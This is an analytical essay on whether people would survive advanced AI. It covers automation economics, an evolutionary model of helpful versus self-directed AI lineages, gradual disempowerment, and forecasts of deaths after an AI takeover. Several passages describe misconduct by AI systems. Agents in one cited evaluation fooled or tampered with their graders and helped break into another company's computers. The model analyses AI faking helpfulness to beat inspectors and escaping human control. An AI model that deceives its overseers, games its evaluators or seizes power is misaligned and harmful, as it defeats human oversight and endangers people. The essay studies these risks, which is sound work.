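So far, however, automation seems to have raised wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in labour's share of income accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. But in their model, once labour's share falls below a certain level, any further fall lowers wages. Their data are also weak evidence about economies that don't need human labour, because they come from economies in which production still needed it.

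People might also remain cheaper than machines at some work for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's model by assuming that physical work takes far more computing to automate than mental work. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often very hard for computers. If computing power stops growing, or if some physical tasks prove impossible to automate, people keep those jobs indefinitely; otherwise, they only keep them for longer.

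In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also expect the high cost of computing to slow the change. One of their examples, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, is already out of date. The best AI score was then 16% and the human average was 62%, but AI models have since scored well above that average. Their doubts about Restrepo's good news for workers hold up better. They argue that materials, space and energy may stay scarce, and that the owners of AI companies may become powerful enough to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

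Restrepo anticipates the point about scarcity, arguing that people own land as well as their labour, so even if wages fell, their wages and rents together would still rise. Korinek and Stiglitz add that governments could tax these rents and share out the revenue without reducing production, because a tax can't shrink the supply of land. Either arrangement could support people whose work was worth almost nothing. But in such an economy the machines would gain little from trading with people. High rents would also mean that the land providing people's income was very valuable to the machines, so an indifferent superintelligence would have most reason to take it.

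## How dependence protects a population and how it can end in subjugation

A stronger group that cannot manage without a weaker one has reason to keep the weaker group alive, however little it cares about them. Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, made this point about machines in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863 (Papers Past, *Darwin Among the Machines*). In *Canterbury Pieces*, he predicted that people would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat us kindly because they would need us to build, feed and repair them.

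Butler thought the machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and that people were keen to give them that ability. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. In a second letter two years later, he rejected this whole view and described machines as extra limbs of the human body.

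Human dependence on farm animals keeps their populations large but doesn't protect individual animals. People keep roughly 1.5 billion cattle, a billion pigs and more than 25 billion chickens at any one time, far more than would exist if nobody wanted meat, milk or eggs. But most chickens raised for meat die at about six weeks old, although a chicken can live for several years. Farmers need the population rather than any particular animal. Males of egg-laying breeds lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth fattening, so hatcheries in most countries kill them soon after they hatch.

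Butler thought that eating meat had made animals' lives happier on balance. That was more plausible for sheep on a New Zealand hillside than it is for hens in cages. An owner has a reason to keep enough useful animals alive and productive, but no reason to let them choose how they live. The same is true of Thompson's patient AI ruler, which spares people because it can tax them. This protection ends when the animals or people stop being useful, as happened with farm horses.

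### Why selection might favour helpful machines

AI systems compete with each other, whereas Butler treated the machines as a single group. If one system uses its resources to help people, and those people then build more machines of every kind, its rivals share the benefit even though only the helpful system gave up resources. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when helping people could still be the winning strategy.

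Lo and Zhao's model follows lineages of AI systems. A lineage is a set of copies with the same training and equipment, such as one company's family of models. Each copy either provides a service to people, which takes a fraction c of its resources, or uses all its resources to make more copies. Lo and Zhao call the helpful behaviour "alignment", whatever the copy's goals. The share of a lineage's copies that help is f, which carries over from one round of training and deployment to the next.

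All the copies in a lineage can fail together, because they share software, chips and power supplies. This happens in a fraction p of the rounds. People then restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they restore only helpful copies, and at s = ½ they make no distinction. The table gives the average number of copies each copy leaves behind.

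| | Normal round | Round with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | m(1 − c) | s × h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed copy | m | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A |

Here m is the number of new copies a self-directed copy makes in a normal round, h_H is what restoration by people adds after a failure, and h_A is what a copy can achieve through self-repair.

Growth multiplies from round to round, so a lineage that loses everything once is gone, however fast it grew before. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, a lineage without helpful copies dies out at the first shared failure. Helping people therefore works like insurance. It slows growth in normal rounds but makes recovery possible. Selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, which is the one where

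f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

or f = 0 if the right-hand side is negative, and f = 1 if it is above 1. The insurance is worth p/c. The rest of the formula subtracts the restoration that self-directed copies get without earning it, and the recovery that copies can manage alone.

Suppose that a shared failure happens in one round out of 50 and that helping costs a tenth of a copy's resources. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, selection favours lineages in which 20% of the copies help. If people restore the right copies only 90% of the time, the share falls to about 8%. It reaches zero when s falls to

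((1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p),

which in this example is about 85.5%.

Self-repair has a threshold too. No copies help once h_A/h_H reaches

(2s − 1)p/((1 − p)c) − (1 − s).

This ratio is about 0.20 with perfect targeting and only 0.06 with 90% accuracy. Even at 0.20, people would still account for five-sixths of a helpful copy's recovery, so Butler's machines could stop being kind to us long before they could do without us.

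Rewarding helpful copies works better than rescuing them. Suppose that in normal rounds people also give the copies they favour extra resources, equal to a fraction B of a copy's usual output. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. With 90% accuracy and c = 0.1, a reward of 12.5% of usual output is enough, and self-repair doesn't change this. But people need resources to give, and providing them gets harder as the machines' economy outgrows theirs.

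### How the protection wears away

If machines can invest in self-repair, selection favors whichever use of their resources yields more recovery. With 95% accuracy and c = 0.1, a unit of resources used to help people yields nine times h_H in recovery. Once a unit used for self-repair yields more than that, helping drops abruptly to zero.

Lo and Zhao show that an increase in the number of machines can have the same effect on its own. They call this dilution. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies after each failure. If self-repair starts at 1% of what people provide per copy, a population 21 times larger raises the ratio to 21%, which is past the threshold, even if the technology doesn't improve. If the machine population can keep growing without human help, the loss becomes permanent.

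Free riding weakens the human side, because checking which systems deserve help takes effort but everyone enjoys the results. In the model, people inherit the habit of checking from their parents. If the benefits are shared equally, those who check have fewer children than those who don't, and the habit dies out. If those who check get enough extra benefit to make up for the effort, the habit can spread, but only once enough people have it. This is less worrying than dilution, because governments can use taxes to pay inspectors instead of relying on people to inherit the habit.

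People can also punish systems they judge to be self-directed, by cutting the computing power available to copy them. Lo and Zhao give an example without shared failures, in which helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and inspectors are wrong one time in ten. Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is lighter, systems grow faster by ignoring people. If it is heavier, inspectors' mistakes hurt helpful systems so much that faking becomes the better strategy. Perfect inspection would remove the upper limit, so improving accuracy can keep helpful systems ahead when increasing the penalty would not. If faking reduces growth less than helping does, no penalty can make helping the best strategy.

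Real AI systems have already tried to get around their inspectors. Lo and Zhao cite an OpenAI evaluation from 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

### Alignment that is too weak for human survival

Helpful behaviour can last indefinitely and still be too rare to save people. If AI's influence keeps rising with its numbers, people survive in the long run only if the share of copies that help, f, is above d/(b + d), where b is the good a helpful copy does for human population growth and d is the harm a self-directed copy does. If b is twice d, more than a third of the copies must help. In the earlier example, with perfect targeting and self-repair at 5% of what people provide, selection holds the share at about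 15%. If the machines can also outgrow people without human help, the human population falls towards zero while some copies are still helping.

Luck can decide the outcome when people's ability to restore machines depends on how many people there are. Growth in the human population then makes helping people more rewarding, which leads to further growth, and a decline reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point, varying only when the shared failures happened. In 52% of the simulations, helpful behaviour became common enough within ten human generations to secure human population growth.

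In the result most favourable to Butler, Lo and Zhao prove that machines that cannot repair themselves at all can't drive the human population to zero, provided there is some limit to how fast they can reduce it. As the population shrinks, people repair fewer machines, so further breakdowns reduce the number of machines. But the result rules out only extinction. The model has no variable for freedom, so the proof would hold equally well if the machines kept people captive as repair workers.

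Lo and Zhao prove these thresholds from their assumptions, so any doubt concerns the assumptions. One is that copies in a lineage act independently. If they all acted together, a lineage would help completely or not at all, and less self-repair would end the helping. Lo and Zhao also assume that self-directed AI lowers human population growth. And they mostly let selection reach its favoured f at once. In three of their examples, though, this took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, and developers can redesign their systems far sooner than that.

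Nobody has reliable values for how often whole lineages fail, how accurately people target their help or how well AI can repair itself. Lo and Zhao therefore tried 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with no self-repair. Enough copies helped in 2.4% of the combinations, and in 36% when people also gave a reward of 20% in normal rounds. Without rewards, but with more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the share required, enough copies helped in 99.7%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and aren't estimates of humanity's chances.

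The insurance argument applies to people as well. Keeping the ability to manage without AI takes resources and helps only when AI fails. If such failures happened in 3% of human generations and independence reduced a person's offspring by 30%, selection would favour a population that was only 10% independent. More reliable AI would lower that share further, which would reduce people's power to control the machines.

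### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. People influence economies, states and cultures openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems cannot run without them, which is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on people in this way.

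In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. The economy therefore mostly consists of people making things for other people, who can pay because they work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and companies produce for whoever receives it. Companies that insist on human approval for each decision lose customers to faster rivals, so even managers who dislike the change have to adopt it.

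States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a school costs a government 30 and raises its later revenue from wage taxes by 50. A government that cared only about revenue would fund it. If AI did most of the work and the school raised revenue by only 5, the same government would close it. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with automated weapons might remove that protection.

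Cultures depend on people to hold and pass on ideas, so an idea that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. This limits the damage it can do. If AI systems could keep such an idea going among themselves, it could outlast the people it harmed.

Repairing one of these systems can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money again. But they now depend on the state for it, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes.

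Obedient AI is not enough to prevent this scenario, because each AI in it may be doing exactly what its owner asks. Each company compares only its own savings and costs, so no one weighs the gains against the harm to humanity from losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend for food and shelter on systems they "neither comprehend nor influence". People might be in a worse position than cattle, because the farm needs its cattle.

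According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. The loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way of regaining that influence. Dependence on AI doesn't by itself show that people have lost influence or that the loss is permanent.

### States that live on oil

Rentier states already get most of their money from a resource such as oil, without needing most of their people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future economy run by AI to these states. Such a government gains little from educating its citizens, and many resource-rich countries have stayed poor. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it won't run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers that an oil state still needs.

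Oil states have a mixed record, as a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog shows. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources in the two decades to 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend oil money on welfare to stay in power.

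*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The paper proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use before they lose interest in their citizens, and this proposal doesn't depend on the claim about Oman.

Norway has done better than either country. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, but it already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found the oil. Similarly, in a model described by Princeton University, regions with more education and social trust before extraction begins are much more likely to develop a varied economy and strong institutions. In the model, a fall in commodity prices can still push a healthy region into dependence on its resource, and that dependence is difficult to escape.

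A reader's comment on *the intelligence curse an essay series* objects that Norway and the Congo, another of Drago and Laine's examples, differ in too many ways to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes. The objection is fair. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison because they differ in fewer ways, though they are still only two countries. These cases do show that living on oil doesn't force a government to neglect its people. Fear of revolt can protect them, and so can strong institutions. AI that predicts and suppresses unrest would remove the first protection, so people's treatment would depend largely on the institutions their country had before AI took over the work.

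The same reader doubts that AI could do every job and yet not be dangerous in itself. If the reader is right, a world in which a few companies and governments comfortably control such systems might quickly give way to a takeover.

### Whether people would notice and resist

The closest thing to a test so far is a study of individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their values or make personal decisions for them. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

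Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data include only conversations that users chose to rate, so a change in who gave ratings might explain the trend. Users also rated these conversations more highly than average. That fits the idea that people may hand over decisions willingly, but it is little evidence of whether governments and companies are becoming less responsive to people.

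Testing that would require agreement on what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. None of these would be enough alone, since AI could make many decisions while people kept the power to reverse them.

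The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks the scenario leaves out too much of how societies behave. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that all its feedback loops make the problem worse and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of advanced AI could therefore set off political conflict before the technology arrives, and the conflict could slow, redirect or reverse AI's spread.

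Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't. Jedlička is right that resistance makes the outcome less certain than it would be in a smooth decline, but he does not show that resistance would succeed. Conflict could speed up the decline if governments that feared each other rushed to automate their armies.

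*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that the returns from automation must go to someone and that remedies for other kinds of disempowerment will be political. Political remedies work best while people are still needed, because a strike can stop an economy that runs on human labour but would have little effect after automation has replaced the strikers.

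## Whether a small amount of care would be enough

A machine that no longer needed people might still care about them a little. Whether that would save them depends on how much the machine would have to give up to spare them.

*But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), by Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that a wholly indifferent AI would kill people, relying on the arguments about energy, sunlight and rival machines. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend), replied the same year that complete indifference is one of the less likely reasons for an AI to kill us. He thought that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against our survival would determine whether we survived.

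### The price of sparing people

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing people. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. Industry that grew as fast as possible would wreck the climate people live in, so machines that kept people alive would have to expand a little more slowly, which he expected to delay them by about a month. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year.

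Delay has a price because the expansion of space keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A probe that left now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are today up to about 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses a fraction

3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

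of the reachable universe, or about one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay loses one part in 66 billion, which is within Christiano's range. The sunlight that falls on the earth hardly matters on this scale, because it is a tiny part of one star's output.

A small share of the machines' resources could keep people alive in very different conditions. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of those resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less. Scanning their brains and running the scans on computers might take only a trillionth. A machine that cared just enough to choose the option requiring the fewest resources could leave people alive in some form but thoroughly subjugated.

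Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year. People would willingly spend far more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and he knows of no intelligent system that we could trust not to care at all.

### What the machine would care about

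Soares answers that making an AI care even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". The care would have to last while the AI became far more capable and reconsidered its own goals. It would also have to be directed at the right thing. An AI trained to please its users might come to value something that usually accompanies their welfare, such as expressions of gratitude. A superintelligence could get more gratitude from puppets built to express it than from people.

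Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI will care slightly about something resembling humans. But it might then replace us with an improved copy, which he counts as killing us. He sees the same problem in human conservation. People who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, or adjust the landscape to their own taste, and end up with something that is no longer nature.

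Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound much more delicate than it is. He argues that if you try to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you try something else, and that you don't need a complete theory of their interests to notice that they would rather not die. Soares replied that people have inconsistent wishes, so they might agree to each of a series of changes and become something they would have rejected at the start. He also said the argument had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them. By then the two disagreed more about whether survivors would have lives they wanted than about whether anyone would survive.

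They also disagree about how far to generalise from humans. People have some kindness towards powerless strangers, which arose as a by-product of evolution. Yudkowsky attributes it to accidents, such as our need to trade favours and our habit of understanding others by imagining ourselves in their place. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness more likely in other minds, which will have causes of their own. He is right about the arithmetic. If ten possible causes each had an independent 20% chance of operating in a given mind, at least one would operate in about 89% of minds (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

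Christiano finds one opposing argument persuasive. Evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not smart enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas companies keep training AI systems as the systems get smarter. If that training often rewarded a system for being unkind, its kindness would eventually disappear. So a small amount of care is more likely to last in a system whose training seldom penalizes kindness.

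### A small share or a fixed sum

An AI that cares slightly about people may not spend even a small share of its resources on them. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* illustrates this with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Even a billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and the AI could have other uses for those stars.

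Another reader gave a numerical example. Suppose an AI loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them. It would therefore leave our solar system alone if that meant giving up only the Sun. But if the delay meant losing a galaxy of 100 billion stars, sparing people would lose it 12,500 times as many points as killing them.

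Greenblatt replies that he means the kind of care that leads an agent to give up a billionth of whatever it has, even after it learns that it is extremely rich. People often behave this way. Few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy, however useful. He accepts that an AI valuing only the final arrangement of matter would not spare people, because it would have no reason to favour the beings already using that matter.

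This objection weakens Christiano's argument more than the size of the universe first suggests. If a machine adds up all the good it can do, people matter relatively less in a richer universe. People would need the machine to have something more like a scruple against killing those who already exist.

### When slight care fails

A machine that cares slightly about keeping people alive might still kill them during its takeover. If killing most of humanity raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, the killings would be worth 1% of everything it hoped to gain. That is ten million times more than it would give up to spare people if it cared enough to sacrifice only a billionth of its gains. Greenblatt therefore thinks that slight care could protect people from industrial expansion, but that only strong care would help much during a takeover.

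Delay would also matter more to an impatient AI. Suppose an AI values whatever it gets a year from now 1% less than what it gets today. Delaying its whole future by a month would then reduce that future's value by about 0.08%, roughly 55 million times more than the loss of galaxies would. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people, so the AIs that would lose most from delay may also be less likely to take over.

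Christiano considers rivalry among AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. For example, two equally strong AIs might double their industries every month and eventually divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one paused for a month to protect people, its rival would become twice as large, and its own share would fall from a half to a third, a loss of one sixth of the universe. If both paused, neither would lose any share, so an enforceable agreement between them would again let them spare people while giving up very little.

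Soares doubts that such contests would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. If he is right, people have less to fear from the danger that worries Christiano most, but what happened to them would depend entirely on what that one AI wanted.

A machine might also have other plans for people or for the earth in particular. Christiano mentions one that wants to turn the earth into a giant data centre, and one that dislikes humans. The reader who wrote about peaches suggests that training could leave an AI with small wishes to maximise obedience to the law or to create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. If small wishes matter, so do these, and some would be fatal. Greenblatt answers that a machine could usually do what it liked with the earth and still keep people alive somewhere. That would work if the machine wanted a data centre, but not if it wanted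 to change people themselves.

Finally, an AI that cared slightly about people might never get round to acting on that care. Greenblatt observes that people and their organisations are bad at fulfilling very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. Parreys' thermal snail, which died out after people drained its Romanian lake, is a possible example. A billionth of the world's yearly output is about $114,000, or less than two thousandths of a cent per person. Most people would probably have been willing to give that much to save the snail, but nobody was in a position to collect it. An AI that planned a whole planet's industry might handle small priorities better, since it could include people's survival in the plan from the beginning.

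### What people spend on nature

Human spending on nature is a rough test of whether a small amount of care is enough. Capacity4dev's *State of finance for nature 2026* (2026) reports a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) finding that $7.3 trillion went to activities directly harmful to nature in 2023. That was about 33 times the $220 billion that went to what UNEP calls nature-based solutions, which include restoring wetlands and forests.

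ELD Initiative's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* (2026) divides the harmful total into $4.9 trillion in private finance, mostly for a few industries such as energy and basic materials, and $2.4 trillion in public subsidies. Investors and governments were paying for electricity, food and buildings, and the destruction was a side effect, although UNEP's news release, in Scimex's *For every dollar we spend protecting nature, we spend $30 destroying it* (2026), describes this as money spent on destroying nature. The figures are therefore a better comparison for an AI that cares slightly than they would be if people were trying to do harm.

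UNEP wants spending on nature-based solutions to reach $571 billion a year by 2030, which would be about 0.5% of the world's output. The $220 billion is about 0.2%, or two million times a billionth, so people easily pass Christiano's test. Nature is still in decline because protecting it means giving up some profitable mines, farms and power stations, and people don't care enough to do that.

The $220 billion also overstates how much people care about other species for their own sake. A restored wetland protects houses from floods, so a town might pay for one purely out of self-interest. Support for protected and conserved areas is smaller and perhaps a better measure of that care, although people benefit from those areas too. This support fell from more than $1.2 billion in 2023 to $1 billion in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *Nature funding falls for second year, putting global conservation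 bargain under strain at COP17*.

The human record therefore supports Christiano's view that a powerful species is likely to care a little, but it is much less reassuring about whether that care would be enough. People would be safe with a machine that cared about them as much as we care about nature only if sparing them required as little sacrifice as he thinks. Rivalry or impatience could make it as great a sacrifice for the machine as saving nature is for us.

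### Others who might pay

An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if somebody else rewarded it for doing so. In the simplest version, machines spreading through space might one day meet an alien civilisation that would trade for living humans or stored records of their brains. Only a few civilisations would need to be interested, because a small reward would be enough.

A second idea is that the AI might be in a simulation. Civilisations that kept control of their own AI could run simulated worlds in which an AI believes it has won, and reward it if it treats the losers kindly. A real AI that had just won could not be sure which kind of world it was in. Let q be the chance it gives to being in such a simulation, and s the reward, as a share of what a real victory would bring. With a price of one billionth, it should spare people if

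q × s > (1 − q) × 10⁻⁹.

If q is one in a million and s is 1%, the left side is 10⁻⁸, ten times the right side. The argument assumes that the AI wants resources outside the simulation and that no other simulators reward the opposite behaviour.

In acausal trade, two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would do, and each helps the other because it predicts that the other is reasoning the same way. A related argument is that an AI's choice is evidence about what similar minds far away will choose, so it might spare the weak in the hope that others spare whatever it values. Christiano thinks arguments like these are quite strong when the AI has so little at stake.

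Soares says that the argument from similar minds looks like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examines it closely. He finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain records and sell them to aliens. But people who ask why an AI wouldn't leave us alone don't usually have being kept in an alien zoo in mind, and he doesn't claim to know whether the most likely outcome is a zoo, a simulation or nothing at all.

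A reader of the Redwood Research post gives a more specific objection to relying on aliens. Besides being kind, they must mind the loss of humanity in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for it. Otherwise they would spend the same money on those other beings. This is a serious difficulty, because aliens who want to do good have no obvious reason to do it by paying the AI that threatens us.

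### Forecasts of deaths after a takeover

Several people have put numbers on these considerations. These numbers are judgements, because nobody has observed a takeover and no data exist to check any of the inputs.

Greenblatt's definition is the most detailed. It counts people as dead if an AI alters them without their consent so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying, but not if they agree to live on as brain scans. It counts the outcome as extinction if everyone is dead within 300 years of the takeover.

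He begins with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or from outside payment. He puts the chance that such a motive would fail at 20%, which gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or about a 70% chance that it exists and is enough. He then allows a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. This reduces the chance of failure to about 15% and raises the overall estimate to 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly, which leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

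| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction; about 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

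The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die from all causes together. Expected deaths are therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of humanity.

The result depends heavily on the chance that an AI has even a small motive to save people. The reader who doubted that aliens would pay put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85%, with the same 20% chance of failure, lowers the chance that a small motive saves people from 68% to 12%. Much of Greenblatt's 85% depends on outside payers, since he thinks the chance that an AI would be slightly kind of its own accord is only a little over 50%.

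His figure for deaths during the takeover rests partly on human coups, which usually kill few people. He thinks killing many people could provoke a stronger response from the survivors, while an AI that waited could build power quietly. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objects that coup leaders want a population to rule, which an AI may not, and that killing people with an engineered virus would make the rest of the AI's plan simpler. The objection weakens the comparison with coups, but an AI that still needed human workers to run its power stations would have a reason to wait.

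In 2023 Christiano made a forecast similar to Greenblatt's, giving about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. In a separate set of estimates that year, he gave a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance of one that would kill most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, again about half. He warned that his answers changed from day to day and asked readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures".

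Greenblatt's figures have also changed. In a comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die in that case, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover about 33%. He later revised this to 40% for the death of more than half of humanity and 20% for more than 99%. The 20% is inconsistent with the 25% for extinction in his 2025 post, since extinction can't be more likely than the death of more than 99% of people. Gaps of this size are unsurprising in guesses of this kind, so differences of five or ten points between forecasters mean little.

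The writer John Clark Levin (2026) expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that it causes extinction or leaves a tiny number of survivors in something like a zoo. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these do not assume a takeover. If one happens, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

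One of his reasons is that people would fight back as the oceans boiled, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. But a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person fed. An AI that powerful could prevent a revolt without killing anyone.

Levin also argues that an AI takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity, rather than far fewer or far more. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Similarly, hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Epidemics fit this pattern less well. The Black Death and the median Amazonian epidemic both killed many people but left at least half alive. Intermediate losses therefore seem quite possible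 if an AI releases a disease and its takeover then fails. They seem less likely after a complete victory, when the AI can decide what happens to the survivors.

His last reason is that a rogue AI may not weigh the consequences of its actions. Current systems that lapse into a confused or malicious persona often defy people. A superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even if this badly damaged its own interests, in which case it would not spare people just because doing so took few resources.

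The 89% looks too high, because it seems to leave out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If only outcomes that kill more than 1% of people count as takeovers, and the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average, expected deaths are (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5)/0.37, or 89% of humanity. The other 63 percentage points cover outcomes that kill at most 1% of people. If takeovers accounted for 10 of those points, expected deaths after a takeover would fall to about 70%.

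## What ants, microbes and gorillas can and cannot show

People who want evidence about how a superintelligence would treat us often look at how humans have treated weaker species. That record is mixed, since people flood anthills without thinking about the ants, yet ants are among the most plentiful animals on land.

### Ants and bacteria

*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) combines 489 studies and estimates that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or 2.5 million for each person. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate lacks data for underground ants and the northern forests. The table compares the paper's figure for the carbon in ants' bodies with figures for other groups from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018).

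| Group | Carbon in their bodies (millions of tonnes) | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 70,000 | about 1,200 times as much |
| Livestock | 100 | 1.7 times as much |
| People | 60 | – |
| Ants | 12 | a fifth |
| Wild mammals | 7 | about a ninth |
| Wild birds | 2 | a thirtieth |

The fact that ants and bacteria flourish beside humans does little to show that people would flourish beside a superintelligence, because the premises of the argument that a far more capable group can destroy a weaker one without hostility are mostly false for these creatures. About 90% of bacteria, by mass, live deep underground or beneath the seafloor, where people have few projects, so there is little conflict. Ants do get in our way, but people could not eradicate them even if they tried, so humans lack the capability that the argument assumes.

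Ants are also a whole family, with more than 15,700 named species and subspecies, whereas humanity is a single species. The family can thrive while many of its species die out. The University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* describes a 2025 study that used the genomes of museum specimens to work out how ant populations in Fiji had changed. Of the species found only in Fiji, 79% had declined, most steeply in the last few hundred years, while ants from elsewhere had multiplied. The researchers could not establish the cause, but one of them, Evan Economo, thinks the newcomers are probably part of it. The few native species that are holding up tend to tolerate farms and towns. The ants people see every day are therefore a biased sample, because they are the ones that can live with us.

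### What makes a species vulnerable

Large animals have done much worse than ants. About half of land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and Bar-On and colleagues report that human activity contributed. They estimate that the total mass of wild land mammals has since fallen to about a seventh of its level before those extinctions.

Much of the change is recent. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals in the 1850s weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) reports that the mass of wild mammals has more than halved over the same period.

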